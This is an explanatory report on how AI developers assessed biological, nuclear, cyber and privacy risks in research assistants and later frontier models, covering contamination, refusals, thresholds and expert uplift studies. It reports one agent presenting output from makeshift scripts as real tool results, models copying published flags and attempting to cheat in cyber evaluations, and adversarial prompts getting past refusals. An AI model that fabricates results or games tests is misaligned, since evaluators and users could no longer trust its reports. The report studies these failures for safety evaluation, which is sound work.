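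The 0 percent score on the long-form questions also depends on deep research refusing to answer, and external testers got past some refusals with adversarial prompts. On a public test of resistance to such prompts, deep research avoided unsafe answers 93 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for GPT-4o and 99 percent for o1. On a much harder set of conversations, chosen because o3-mini had failed on them, it did so only 50 percent of the time. The 0 percent score is therefore good evidence of how deep research responded to OpenAI's test questions, but weaker evidence of what a determined user could get from it.

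#### What experts made of it

Biosecurity experts from the firm Signature Science probed the pre-mitigation model on 31 scenarios involving novel designs, because written questions have known answers and cannot test whether a model can come up with something new. None reached a high or critical level. The experts did see a meaningful improvement over o1. While o1 was good at gathering relevant knowledge, deep research could also connect knowledge from unrelated sources and apply it in a new way. But it never produced an answer that they judged both novel and technically feasible.

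OpenAI then consulted a different group of experts, who had used both versions for a limited time and seen the test results. They judged that the average novice would "not be fully enabled" by deep research to create a biological threat. This is somewhat reassuring, but full enablement is a demanding standard. In the invented four-step chain, the assistant quadrupled the user's chance of success, but a user with about a 3 percent chance is not fully enabled. Help can be meaningful and still fall well short of full enablement, so the experts' judgment is compatible with OpenAI's comment that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help.

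#### How little browsing added

Browsing added about 1 point on ProtocolQA, 2 on BioLP-Bench, 3 on the hazardous-knowledge questions and 4 on the tacit-knowledge test, if the passage on that test reports the gain correctly. These gains are small, so in early 2025 the model could already provide most of what deep research could contribute on these biology tests without browsing.

A critic could fairly argue from this that research assistants as such add little risk, at least for short questions with definite answers. Browsing might help more with a long project, where the user doesn't know what to ask and the useful material is spread over many documents, but none of these tests resembled such a project. The same figures also weaken the case for bounding misuse risk by taking tools away. With browsing off, deep research was even more confined than the product, yet its biology scores barely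 fell.

### The nuclear comparison

Deep research's scores on nuclear and radiological questions were just as impressive, but OpenAI was much less concerned. It believed that deep research could not meaningfully assist in the development of nuclear or radiological weapons. A specialist at MIT wrote two sets of questions for OpenAI, which had never appeared online. On 222 multiple-choice questions about nuclear engineering, deep research with browsing scored 3 points above o1. On 87 questions that required expert or tacit knowledge, it scored 74 percent.

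The 74 percent here is less worrying than the 68 or 72 percent in biology, partly because the physical steps are harder. OpenAI pointed out that governments tightly control fissile material and the facilities for enriching and reprocessing it, and that all of this is expensive and hard to hide. Hardly anyone could complete the physical steps in the four-step chain, however good the report. The 2023 framework had already described the material requirements for biological and chemical threats as "not as onerous".

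The nuclear case is the clearest example of a real limit on what a reader can do with a report, but that limit comes from guards, inspectors and the price of equipment, not from confining deep research to gathering information. OpenAI also used no classified information, so it could not assess some steps in developing a weapon, and it thought a comprehensive evaluation would need the US Department of Energy. Its conclusion therefore rests more on the difficulty of obtaining the materials than on having shown that the model lacked the knowledge.

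### Hacking exercises and answers found online

Deep research was the first model that OpenAI rated Medium for cybersecurity. OpenAI tested it on more than 100 capture-the-flag exercises, which are hacking-competition puzzles. Competitors break into a deliberately vulnerable system, or analyse a file, to recover a secret string called the flag. An in-house expert sorted the exercises into high-school, collegiate and professional levels.

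OpenAI made 16 attempts at each exercise and reported a measure called pass@12, under which an exercise counts as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. This is a generous way to keep score. If a model has chance p of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the exercise within 12 attempts is

1 − (1 − p)¹²

If p is only 10 percent, that is 72 percent. The measure makes sense for attackers who can easily keep trying, but it also exaggerates the effect of shortcuts, because a model that happens to find a published solution in one of 12 attempts gets full credit.

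Browsing raised scores on this measure substantially, especially at the collegiate level, where they went from 55 to 91 percent. But the exercises came from past competitions, and competitors often publish their solutions. When OpenAI reviewed the model's runs, it saw that in many of them the model had found crucial steps, or the flag itself, in a published solution. This is browsing contamination, a test score inflated because the model found answers or hints online.

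To see how much it mattered, OpenAI removed the contaminated runs and recalculated. It switched to single-attempt scores for this, because some exercises no longer had 12 valid attempts:

| Level | Within 12 attempts, no browsing | Within 12 attempts, browsing | Single attempt, browsing | Single attempt, browsing, contaminated runs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 82% | 92% | 62.9% | 59.1% |
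| Collegiate | 55% | 91% | 56.8% | 39% |
| Professional | 47% | 70% | 29.6% | 17.7% |

The single-attempt collegiate score fell by nearly a third, and the professional one by about 40 percent. Both were then within the margin of error of the scores without browsing. OpenAI concluded that most of the apparent improvement came from contamination, and that browsing might not meaningfully improve the model's hacking ability.

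The conclusion is reasonable, though deleting runs is a rough correction. A model that found a hint might have solved the exercise anyway, which would make 39 percent too low. It might also search hardest when it is stuck, which would leave mostly easy runs and make 39 percent too high. Hiding the leaked pages and rerunning the test would be a cleaner method.

The Medium rating did not depend on any of this, because deep research reached OpenAI's indicator for Medium without browsing. Without browsing, it also scored nearly three times as high as o1 on the collegiate exercises, although o1's score came from a slightly older set and may have been too low. Deep research fell short of the indicator for High even when OpenAI counted the contaminated runs in the model's favour.

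#### How common contamination is

CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI, found the same problem when it searched its own logs in late 2025. Models had solved some of the 40 exercises in a set called Cybench by looking up published solutions. GPT-5 had done this three times and o3 once. The reviewers found no such cases among the other models they checked, including Claude Opus 4, but cautioned that their search could have missed some.

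Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, gave an existing hacking agent a web search tool, and its success rate on a set of old competition exercises rose from 12.59 to 24.07 percent. The logs contained 71 attempts to use existing solutions, and in 63 of these the agent looked directly for the flag. To get a fairer measure, they entered agents in competitions that were still under way, for which no solutions existed yet. Agents without the added search tool averaged 6.3 percent there, compared with 14.4 percent on the old exercises. Harder exercises may explain some of that gap, but it suggests that the models had also memorised old solutions during training, which switching off the browser does not fix.

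Leaked answers sometimes have only a tiny effect on scores. After improving its detection of them, Anthropic revised the *Claude Opus 4.6 system card* and lowered the best single-agent score on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, from 83.97 to 83.73 percent. In a multi-agent version of the test, Anthropic found 11 suspicious solutions, blocked the leaks and reran those problems. The agents still got 8 of the 11 right.

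*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain the range. It reports that contamination raised research assistants' scores on six sets of medical questions by up to 4 percent. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 sampled questions, but its score rose only from 97 percent without search to 99 percent with it. It could already answer nearly all the questions, so finding the answers online could hardly help. Contamination inflates a score most when answers are easy to find and the model could not have produced them itself, as with the harder hacking exercises.

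Testers can reduce the problem by writing new questions and never publishing them, as OpenAI did for several of its biology and nuclear tests, or by confining the system to a fixed collection of documents. A fixed collection makes comparisons fairer, but the test is then less like the product, which can search anywhere. Restricting sources also does not always prevent leaks. Wang and colleagues tested one assistant that appears to rely on curated sources such as the medical database PubMed. They found no leaks on one set of questions, but a leakage rate of 78 percent on a set written from PubMed articles. Models can also take shortcuts other than looking up answers. In 2026 AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reported that every model it had tested for cheating in cyber evaluations had attempted it.

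#### When finding the answer is the danger

Contamination spoils a test of reasoning, but whether it spoils a test of misuse risk depends on the task. CAISI considers a solution contaminated if the model used information that the testers did not intend it to use and that would not be available in the realistic setting the test imitates. Someone attacking a company's network will not find a published explanation of how to break into that network, so a flag copied from a blog shows little about the model's ability to help the attacker.

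Much of biology is different because real laboratory methods are published in journals, and a user who wants one does not care whether the model worked it out or found it. OpenAI allowed for this in the virology test. It had never published the questions, and the model could not find their answers online, but browsing still improved the score by turning up relevant information, and OpenAI counted that gain as real.

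A strict decontamination policy could make a research assistant look safer than it is, because blocking every page that helped with an answer would prevent testers from measuring what the assistant can do with research. A sensible policy would block answer keys and leave other sources available, but the two can be hard to tell apart. OpenAI described runs in which the model found partial write-ups without looking for them, and others in which it searched for solutions but found only write-ups of different exercises. OpenAI did not count the second kind as contamination.

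#### The model and the product

In the hacking tests, OpenAI let deep research run commands on a Linux computer loaded with common hacking tools. The product had a browser and a sealed-off Python sandbox, but no access to such a computer. The cybersecurity rating therefore describes the model more than the confined product people could use.

The other ratings are similar. OpenAI rated deep research Medium for model autonomy largely because it scored 68 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, although people would not choose a report-writing product for that job. OpenAI also rated it Medium for persuasion, even though it considered deep research slow, expensive and therefore "ill-suited to scaled persuasion campaigns". It estimated that human graders would find an argument from one of its recent models, including deep research, more persuasive than a randomly chosen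 human reply about 80 to 90 percent of the time.

OpenAI was cautious in giving deep research no credit in the cyber tests for lacking the tools. Testing only the product could have made it look safer. But the tests therefore did not measure the effect of confinement. A user with a laptop could, in principle, run the commands that the model suggested and paste the results back. That would be slower than the test set-up, and the user would need enough skill to keep up. OpenAI did not test how much of the 55 or 91 percent would remain if a person had to carry out the commands.

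Even the full test set-up was much easier than a real attack. Competitors in a capture-the-flag exercise know that a vulnerability exists, get a hint about where to start and face little or no risk. Real attackers have to combine several weaknesses, avoid defenders and sort useful findings from useless ones. OpenAI cited these differences when it judged that releasing the model posed no significant risk to the general public. It also announced plans for tests on a realistic simulated network.

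### Assembling facts about people

Browsing enables the misuse of personal information more directly than it enables hacking or biological misuse. A newsletter lists scholarship winners, a running club posts its results, and someone mentions their street in a forum. Each fact is harmless on its own, and people had ordinary reasons for publishing it, but together the facts can show where a person lives, whom they know and when they are out. Privacy researchers call this the mosaic effect.

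OpenAI tested how well deep research followed its policies on personal data. On 55 cases that staff wrote by hand, the released system scored 0.96 out of 1, and a version OpenAI labelled "rails free" scored 0.69. On 200 machine-written cases, the scores were 0.98 and 0.78. If each score is the share of cases the system handled correctly, the safeguards cut failures from about 17 to 2 in the first set and from 44 to 4 in the second.

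That large improvement shows how much of the protection came from the safeguards. The product's inability to send messages or visit people did not raise either score. But the tests are small, and they measure whether the model followed a policy. They don't measure how complete a profile deep research could build when it did comply with a request, or how many real requests would look innocent enough to get through.

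They also do not cover every way of finding people. One of OpenAI's external testers used deep research to identify the social media and communication channels of a group with a history of promoting violence. Journalists, police officers and would-be recruits might all want that list.

#### Research on profiling and re-identification

Academic researchers were slow to take up the subject. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from the previous decade and found that 92 percent dealt with models memorising their training data or with protecting chats from direct leaks. The remaining 8 percent covered three other risks, including compiling public facts about a person. Mireshghallah and Li singled out deep research as a tool that makes such facts easy to find. In their example, ChatGPT's deep research found the name of someone's cat, which matters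 because many websites ask for a pet's name to recover a password.

Profiling people appears to have become cheap. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an auditing agent that starts from a few basic facts about a person and assembles a profile from public sources. More than 90 percent of the facts it reported were accurate, and it did better than human analysts. Each profile took under 10 minutes and cost less than $3.

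Re-identification means working out who wrote or said something anonymous. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their real names, and removed the identifying details. An AI agent with web search then correctly named 226 of them, or 67 percent, for $1 to $4 per person. It got 25 wrong and gave no answer for most of the rest, so about 90 percent of the names it offered were correct.

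Lermen and colleagues cautioned that these people were easier to find than most, since someone who links a forum account to a professional profile is not trying very hard to hide and may have left more clues. The agent was also given interviews with 33 scientists whose names had really been withheld. It identified 9 of them, as far as the researchers could verify by hand, which is still a lot for anyone who relies on anonymity. For two others it offered names that didn't fit, and it declined or gave up on the remaining 22.

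They attributed the change to reduced effort rather than superhuman skill. A good investigator would recognise the clues, but might need hours for each person and would therefore investigate only important targets. An AI agent makes it practical to investigate thousands of people whom nobody would have bothered with before. Wrong answers matter too, because a harasser given the wrong name may go after a stranger.

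*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested how much web search helps models identify people from interviews. Wen and Li created 822 synthetic interviews from public information about real people, so they knew the right answer in every case. They ran four models with and without search, and blocked results from the forum where they had found the people because those pages could most easily have given away the answers. All four models did better with search. Kimi K3, for example, made confident identifications in 39.4 percent of interviews with search and 12.3 percent without. This is a much clearer benefit from browsing than OpenAI found in biology, or in hacking once it had removed the contaminated runs.

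Still, three of the models could name between 15 and 28 percent of the people without search. Removing search would therefore reduce the problem but not end it, and the system could no longer work as a research assistant.

Wen and Li also told the models to protect privacy. On a sample of interviews where identification was possible, this reduced accuracy from 75.1 to 21.6 percent, more than any other defence they tested. But in 37 percent of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already retrieved it, and in 58 percent its answer still included details that set the person apart. A reader could enter those details into an ordinary search engine. Scores like OpenAI's 0.96, which measure how well a system complies with a policy, can fail to reflect this kind of leak unless the graders also check what a determined reader could work out from the answer.

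## Expert assessments and later risk ratings

When OpenAI rated deep research Medium in February 2025, it expected its models to reach the High level for biology soon. Five months later it rated ChatGPT agent High. ChatGPT agent could act online as well as do research, but the evidence OpenAI published suggests that the higher risk came from the system's knowledge and ability to find information rather than its new ability to act.

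### A High rating without definitive evidence

In the ChatGPT agent system card, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, its standard for a High rating. It applied the rating and the associated safeguards as a precaution.

OpenAI's reason was that several recent gains could together carry a model across the threshold, even though each looked minor by itself. Earlier models were already close, and ChatGPT agent was somewhat better. A developer who checks only whether each new model is much more dangerous than the last could find that none is and still end up well past the threshold.

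Precaution can make sense even if the model is probably below the threshold. Let q be the probability that it is above, H the harm that safeguards would prevent in that case, and C the cost of the safeguards, including the harmless questions they block. Treating the model as High is then worthwhile when

q × H > C

If H is a hundred times C, any q above 1 percent is enough. OpenAI published no such calculation, and nobody can estimate H with much confidence, but the formula shows why a developer might act long before the evidence is definitive.

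OpenAI also had less reason to avoid a precautionary High rating, because under its April 2025 framework that rating no longer blocked a release. The new rule may partly explain why ChatGPT agent was rated High and deep research Medium, and the difference in ratings does not measure how much more dangerous ChatGPT agent was.

The written tests alone would hardly have justified the change. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models at virology troubleshooting. It achieved the highest score so far on ProtocolQA, the short-answer test of faulty laboratory protocols, but remained below the median expert's 42 percent. OpenAI had reported 43 percent for o3 on that test, but lowered the figure after removing more contaminated answers. Experts from Signature Science again assessed whether the model could help with novel threats, and found that it could summarise the published literature but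 added little beyond existing resources.

### Where retrieval helped

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, produced more informative evidence. Eight members of its AI group tested a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent, which lacked the usual safety training. To see whether it could answer questions that o3 could not, they chose hard questions, which o3 had answered correctly in at most 3 of 10 runs, and control questions, which o3 always got right.

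On SecureBio's virology test, ChatGPT agent answered the 10 control questions and failed the 15 hard ones, just as o3 would have done. It scored below o3 on two unpublished tests, but the product apparently changed while SecureBio was running them and began answering after a single reasoning step of about 15 seconds, without its usual long series of searches.

The improvement appeared on World-Class Biology, a test for which experienced biologists had written questions that only a small number of scientists could answer. SecureBio picked ten questions that depended mainly on a thorough literature search. Some required a fact found in only one publication, and others a combination of particular papers. ChatGPT agent answered 4 of the 10 correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

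Four correct answers are not many. If ChatGPT agent had really been no better than o3, with a 15 percent chance on each question, it would still have got at least 4 right about 5 percent of the time:

P(4 or more of 10) = 1 − (0.197 + 0.347 + 0.276 + 0.130) ≈ 0.05

The choice of questions also favoured the newer model. SecureBio chose these ten partly because o3 usually got them wrong, so another model of equal ability that made different mistakes would tend to do better on them. But the hard virology questions were selected in a similar way, and ChatGPT agent did not improve on those. This makes it more plausible that the gain on the ten questions came from searching the literature.

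SecureBio concluded that the system performed at roughly o3's level, but did better on tasks that benefited from finding and analysing several sources. Two SecureBio virologists spent about ten hours questioning the system and noticed that its citations and links were more accurate than those of earlier models, which made obscure publications easier to reach. The virologists could also combine background, planning and practical questions in one request, where earlier models had needed several.

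These are the abilities of a research assistant, and they qualify the earlier finding that browsing added only a few points to deep research's biology scores. Most of OpenAI's questions were short and had definite answers, while SecureBio looked for questions that required a search. The average gain from browsing can be small even when the gain is larger on the questions where a user most needs help.

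### What seven experts thought of it

OpenAI invited seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to use a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent for three to five hours each. They tried knowledge tasks, such as finding information about protocols and troubleshooting, and agentic tasks, such as operating biological design software. In a survey afterward, they rated the agent's success on these tasks at about 7.7 out of 10 on average.

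The experts put the system at about the level of a subject-matter expert on knowledge tasks, but it did worse on agentic tasks, perhaps because of incomplete answers and technical faults. SecureBio had seen an example of this weakness when ChatGPT agent, unable to install or run a design tool, wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's real results.

The experts thought the system could give substantial uplift, particularly to graduate students and to researchers outside their own field who already had laboratory experience. It could reduce days of reading to minutes. A less experienced user, such as an undergraduate with some knowledge of biology, would still need practical skill and critical judgment. Some details the model supplied were wrong, and these errors could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars.

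Such errors are a real obstacle to misuse, especially for people who cannot recognise them. But like the failed attempts in the four-step chain, they slow a user without necessarily stopping them. The experts saw the main danger in a resourceful, persistent novice. OpenAI likewise expected that anyone trying to cause severe biological harm would have to keep returning to the model for weeks or months.

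The 7.7 is limited evidence because it comes from seven people who spent perhaps 21 to 35 hours with the system in total, and it depends on which tasks they attempted and what each of them counted as success. More fundamentally, it measures how well the system performed for experts, and an expert's impression of a novice's chances is only an informed guess at uplift. Trials that randomly assign people to work with or without AI can measure uplift directly.

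### Knowledge and the power to act

ChatGPT agent's other ratings support the view that its High rating for biology was due to knowledge. If the ability to act had made the system much more dangerous, cybersecurity would have been a likely place to see the effect. But ChatGPT agent performed about as well as o3 on hacking exercises and stayed below High. OpenAI also tested it on a simulated company network, a type of test it had promised when it released deep research. Even with hints, none of the models could complete the attack until OpenAI gave them part of the solution as code. ChatGPT agent also did not improve on tasks related to AI self-improvement.

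In biology, the experts found the system best at answering questions and worst at carrying out tasks, and SecureBio found an improvement mainly where the system had to search. A version that could search but not fill in forms or buy anything would probably have had most of the abilities that concerned them.

This is an inference, since OpenAI did not test such a version. Its assessment also included the agentic tasks, and technical faults may have hidden some of the model's abilities. A more reliable agent might add considerable risk, but OpenAI rated the model High without one.

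### Thresholds for help and thresholds for action

A risk rating depends on how the developer defines its thresholds, and definitions differ. Some thresholds concern how much a model helps a person, and a system that only gathers information can meet them. Others concern what a model does on its own, which usually requires tools that a research assistant lacks.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives OpenAI's current definitions, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives Anthropic's. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones.

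| Threshold | What a model must be able to do | Help or independent action |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High in biology | Meaningfully help novices create known severe threats | Help |
| OpenAI, Critical in biology | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention | Either |
| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity | Develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plan and execute a new kind of attack from a broad goal | Independent action |
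| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain known weapons and deploy them | Help |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace the scarce expertise that a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop and deploy new weapons | Help |

CB-2, the most demanding of Anthropic's weapons thresholds, requires a model to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. But a specialist can be indispensable to a team without doing any of its laboratory work. A model that gave equally good advice could cross the threshold while the team did all the physical work, so even CB-2 does not require the ability to act.

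The earlier version of CB-2 concerned assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' policies. The newer version requires the model to substitute functionally for world-leading expertise. Anthropic called this a clarification, but a model that made an expert-backed team much faster without replacing its best specialist might meet the old threshold but not the new one.

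The thresholds in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* are called critical capability levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody takes measures against it. To set them, Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable routes to a harm and works out the minimum capabilities a model would need for each. The September 2025 version has separate sets of levels for misuse, for machine learning research and for misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The misuse levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concern models that assist in developing such weapons, so these levels too can apply to a system that only answers questions.

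Google DeepMind keeps much the same division in version 3.1, published in April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of that version, places weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation under misuse, and machine learning research and misalignment in a second group.

The three companies therefore largely agree about weapons. Each has at least one threshold that a model can cross by helping someone, so a developer could not use these definitions to argue that a model is safe because it only reads and writes reports.

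#### Critical for cybersecurity

Confinement has more to offer in cybersecurity. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach Critical in that category. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI added an important condition, "with the right tools and access".

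Astra scored 100 percent on a set of exercises built from known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine. Contamination was again a concern, and OpenAI thought the score might be inflated because Astra had failed to exploit the flaw in one exercise and succeeded by recalling a different published one. OpenAI therefore built newer exercises from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. On these, Astra still far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also discovered two flaws that nobody had reported.

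A research assistant built on the same model would lack the tools and access mentioned in OpenAI's condition, so it could not run an attack. Confinement would therefore remove much of the basis for the Critical rating. But the model would still understand software flaws, and its written reports could use that understanding to help a skilled attacker.

### OpenAI's newest biology ratings

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra High in biology, the same as ChatGPT agent, and again called the rating precautionary. It used four tests of practical laboratory knowledge. For each it set an indicative threshold, based mostly on the score of an expert at about the 80th percentile:

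| Test | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA, 108 short-answer questions | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, 60 questions | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench, 156 short-answer questions | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

TroubleshootingBench is the most useful addition to the tests OpenAI had used for deep research. PhD scientists wrote down 52 procedures they had used in their own laboratories, altering any that came from publications, and described realistic mistakes and their results. The model had to work out what had gone wrong. The questions relied on tacit knowledge, and the answers were not online. Astra did considerably better than most of the 12 experts who set the human baseline.

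Yet on ProtocolQA, which covers well-known published methods, Astra scored about as well as the median expert. Deep research had scored 28 percent in early 2025, so AI systems roughly closed the gap with the median expert on this test in nineteen months. On the virology questions, Astra was far ahead of most specialists.

Astra's refusals make its result on the tacit-knowledge test hard to interpret. The model had learned to refuse many questions about dangerous biology, so its raw score understates its ability. OpenAI therefore counted every refusal as a correct answer, which gives an upper bound on the score. This adjustment adds 16 of the 60 questions, or nearly 27 percentage points. Without it, Astra answered the equivalent of 38 questions correctly. To reach the threshold of 48, it would have had to answer at least 10 of the 16 refused questions correctly, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

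SecureBio, which also tested Astra, handled refusals differently. It left refused questions out of the calculation. Applied to the same 60 questions, the three methods would give these scores:

- counting refusals as wrong: 38 ÷ 60 = 63 percent
- leaving refusals out: 38 ÷ 44 = 86 percent
- counting refusals as correct: 54 ÷ 60 = 90 percent

Comparing models from two developers can therefore mislead if the developers treat refusals differently. A model that refuses more may even appear more knowledgeable.

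Under SecureBio's method, Astra scored 57.8 percent on the organisation's virology test, the highest score SecureBio had seen. Astra was about level with GPT-5.6 Sol on a test about human pathogens and 6 points behind it on World-Class Biology. OpenAI considered two of its own four tests close to saturation, the point at which models score too high for a test to distinguish between them. It also left open the possibility that laboratory trials with people would change its conclusion.

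For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI used four tests of scientific prediction. In one, the model had to predict how small changes to a human protein would affect the protein's function, and OpenAI compared the predictions with unpublished laboratory measurements. Astra stayed below the threshold on all four tests. But OpenAI found the thresholds difficult to set and relied heavily on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, so the thresholds are less firm than the human baselines in the table.

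GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17, 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that OpenAI kept the model's High rating for biology and Critical rating for cybersecurity, and raised its AI self-improvement rating to High. In biology, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) described mixed changes from earlier models rather than a distinct step up.

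OpenAI has also started to look more closely at independent action in biology. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a new evaluation that measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out by itself, using harmless organisms. This test is relevant to the part of the Critical definition that concerns work without human intervention. Measuring this ability separately makes sense because a high score would indicate a different danger from that posed by a model that gives good advice.

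ChatGPT agent and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same biology rating, High, although sixteen months of rapid progress separate them. Developers can use a level this broad to decide when to apply safeguards, but the public can learn little from it about how much the risk has grown since a model first reached that level.

### Anthropic's decision on CB-2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, on September 1, 2026. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos. Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, as it had for two earlier models that year, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5.

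Anthropic stated in the system card's summary that the model had CB-1 capabilities, but wrote in the detailed discussion that it was difficult to be fully confident and that it had treated earlier models as CB-1 "conservatively". Like OpenAI, it preferred to apply the safeguards before settling the question.

The model scored well above human experts on written tests, including 0.58 on a virology test on which experts averaged 0.221. So the case that it fell short of CB-2 rested largely on the assessments of people who had worked with it. Experts in biology, chemistry and biosecurity developed scenarios with a helpful-only version of the model. They then scored how much it had helped, from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert).

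The biology experts' median score was 2, meaning the model gave specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemistry experts thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the other gave it a 0. No one gave it a 4. The experts rated the scenarios as largely feasible, but they had guided the model towards them, so those ratings partly reflect the experts' own skill.

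The model's mistakes were much like those experts had found in ChatGPT agent a year earlier. It made calculation errors of a factor of ten, presented guesses as established figures, and reassured users about practical obstacles until somebody challenged it. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught more of these errors. It rarely came up with new ideas and tended to return to the same design however people phrased their requests.

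Another exercise, run by Anthropic and Frontier Design Group, gave a less reassuring result. Five biologists with PhD-level training each worked with a specialist in using language models to plan a defence of crops against an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The teams with plant disease experts scored slightly higher on average, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

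Anthropic agreed with Frontier Design Group that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. That would be considerable uplift from a model that gave only advice. But the exercise was too small to establish it. If the model had made expertise irrelevant and the rankings were random, the two specialist teams would still have taken the top two places one time in ten, since there are ten ways to choose two teams from five. Even that result would have been weak evidence that expertise still mattered, so the specialists' failure to achieve it is weak evidence that expertise no longer mattered.

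#### How firm is the conclusion?

The published evidence favours Anthropic's conclusion. A team in which nobody can recognise a tenfold error still lacks a specialist's expertise, and poor judgment about which ideas to pursue is a serious handicap in original research. Outside reviewers agreed that the model probably fell short of CB-2, but criticised the lack of an independent check and how much the decision depended on a few experts.

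Both criticisms are fair. When three chemistry experts give scores that range from 0 to 3, a fourth expert's score could easily change the overall assessment. Anthropic brought in outsiders to rate scenarios and design tests, and for risks from autonomous AI it drew on testing by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. But no independent organisation published a verdict on whether the model had crossed the CB-2 threshold.

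A further objection concerns a test in which the model analysed and designed RNA sequences. Anthropic compared it with 57 skilled people, who were told to spend no more than two to three hours on the task. The model had two hours of tool use and a limit of one million tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Models often do better on hard problems with more time and tokens, and a well-resourced team could pay for both. A low score under these limits is therefore not very reassuring about what such a team could achieve with the model.

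It is also unclear whether the thresholds are in the right places. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that Anthropic added protections related to CB-2 for Mythos 5 even though it had judged the model to be below that threshold. The essay proposes warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2, based on how far a model has reduced particular bottlenecks. These levels would make it easier for outsiders to follow decisions that developers now make case by case.

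Anthropic partly addressed the concern by applying the expanded restrictions on dual-use biology to Mythos 5.1 too, so the safeguards did not depend on Anthropic being right about CB-2. But without intermediate levels, outsiders cannot easily tell what evidence would lead Anthropic to add or relax a restriction.

Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next version. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) describes one underlying model, with strong biology safeguards for the general public and a verification programme for biomedical researchers who need fewer restrictions.

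### What developers disclose

Much of this criticism is possible only because the developers published their evidence. Anthropic issues a system card with each model and periodically publishes a risk report covering all its models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with some passages removed, lists the updated threshold for new weapons among its changes. Readers can therefore see both that the threshold changed and how the models performed against it.

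OpenAI's recent system cards give the score and the indicative threshold for most of the biology tests, so an outsider can see, for instance, that one result depends on refused questions. OpenAI also gives SecureBio a short time to test models before release, and SecureBio publishes findings under its own name. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, delivered preliminary findings four days later and completed its final report on November 13, just before the launch. That is enough time to run existing tests, but hardly enough to follow a persistent user over weeks or months.

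Google DeepMind publishes safety reports with its evaluation results and summarises them in shorter model cards, according to its *Frontier safety* page. Its approach to weapons risk is closer to calculating expected harm than a pass mark on a test would be. For the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, staff used case studies, published research and surveys of experts to identify scenarios in which the model might give somebody meaningful uplift, then tried to estimate the additional harm. They described the estimates as highly uncertain because historical data is so scarce, and used them mainly to decide which scenarios deserved most attention.

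These companies all train their own leading models. California's law requires large developers of that kind to publish risk assessments. A small firm that builds a research assistant on another company's model would normally have no such duty, although its choice of search tools, databases and filters also affects what a user can learn. SecureBio's results for ChatGPT agent suggest that these choices can matter, since the gain over o3 appeared on questions that required a good search. The model developer's system card may not cover the search system that the smaller firm adds.

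## Controlled trials of people working with AI

A High rating in biology is a prediction that, with the model's help, a novice could do something that was previously beyond them. Most of the evidence behind such ratings comes from models answering questions alone, or from experts estimating how a novice would do. A controlled trial tests the prediction directly. Researchers split similar people into two groups, give one group AI and the other only the internet, set both the same task and compare the results.

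### What a control group adds

A benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, measures how well a model answers, which can differ greatly from how much it helps a person. One of the researchers behind the largest laboratory trial so far gives an example in an account published by METR (2026). In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, yet nobody knew whether a novice could use it to do laboratory work. Experts had written those questions in technical vocabulary. A novice has to notice the problem, describe it and recognise a bad answer. The novice might also have solved the problem without the model, by watching a video.

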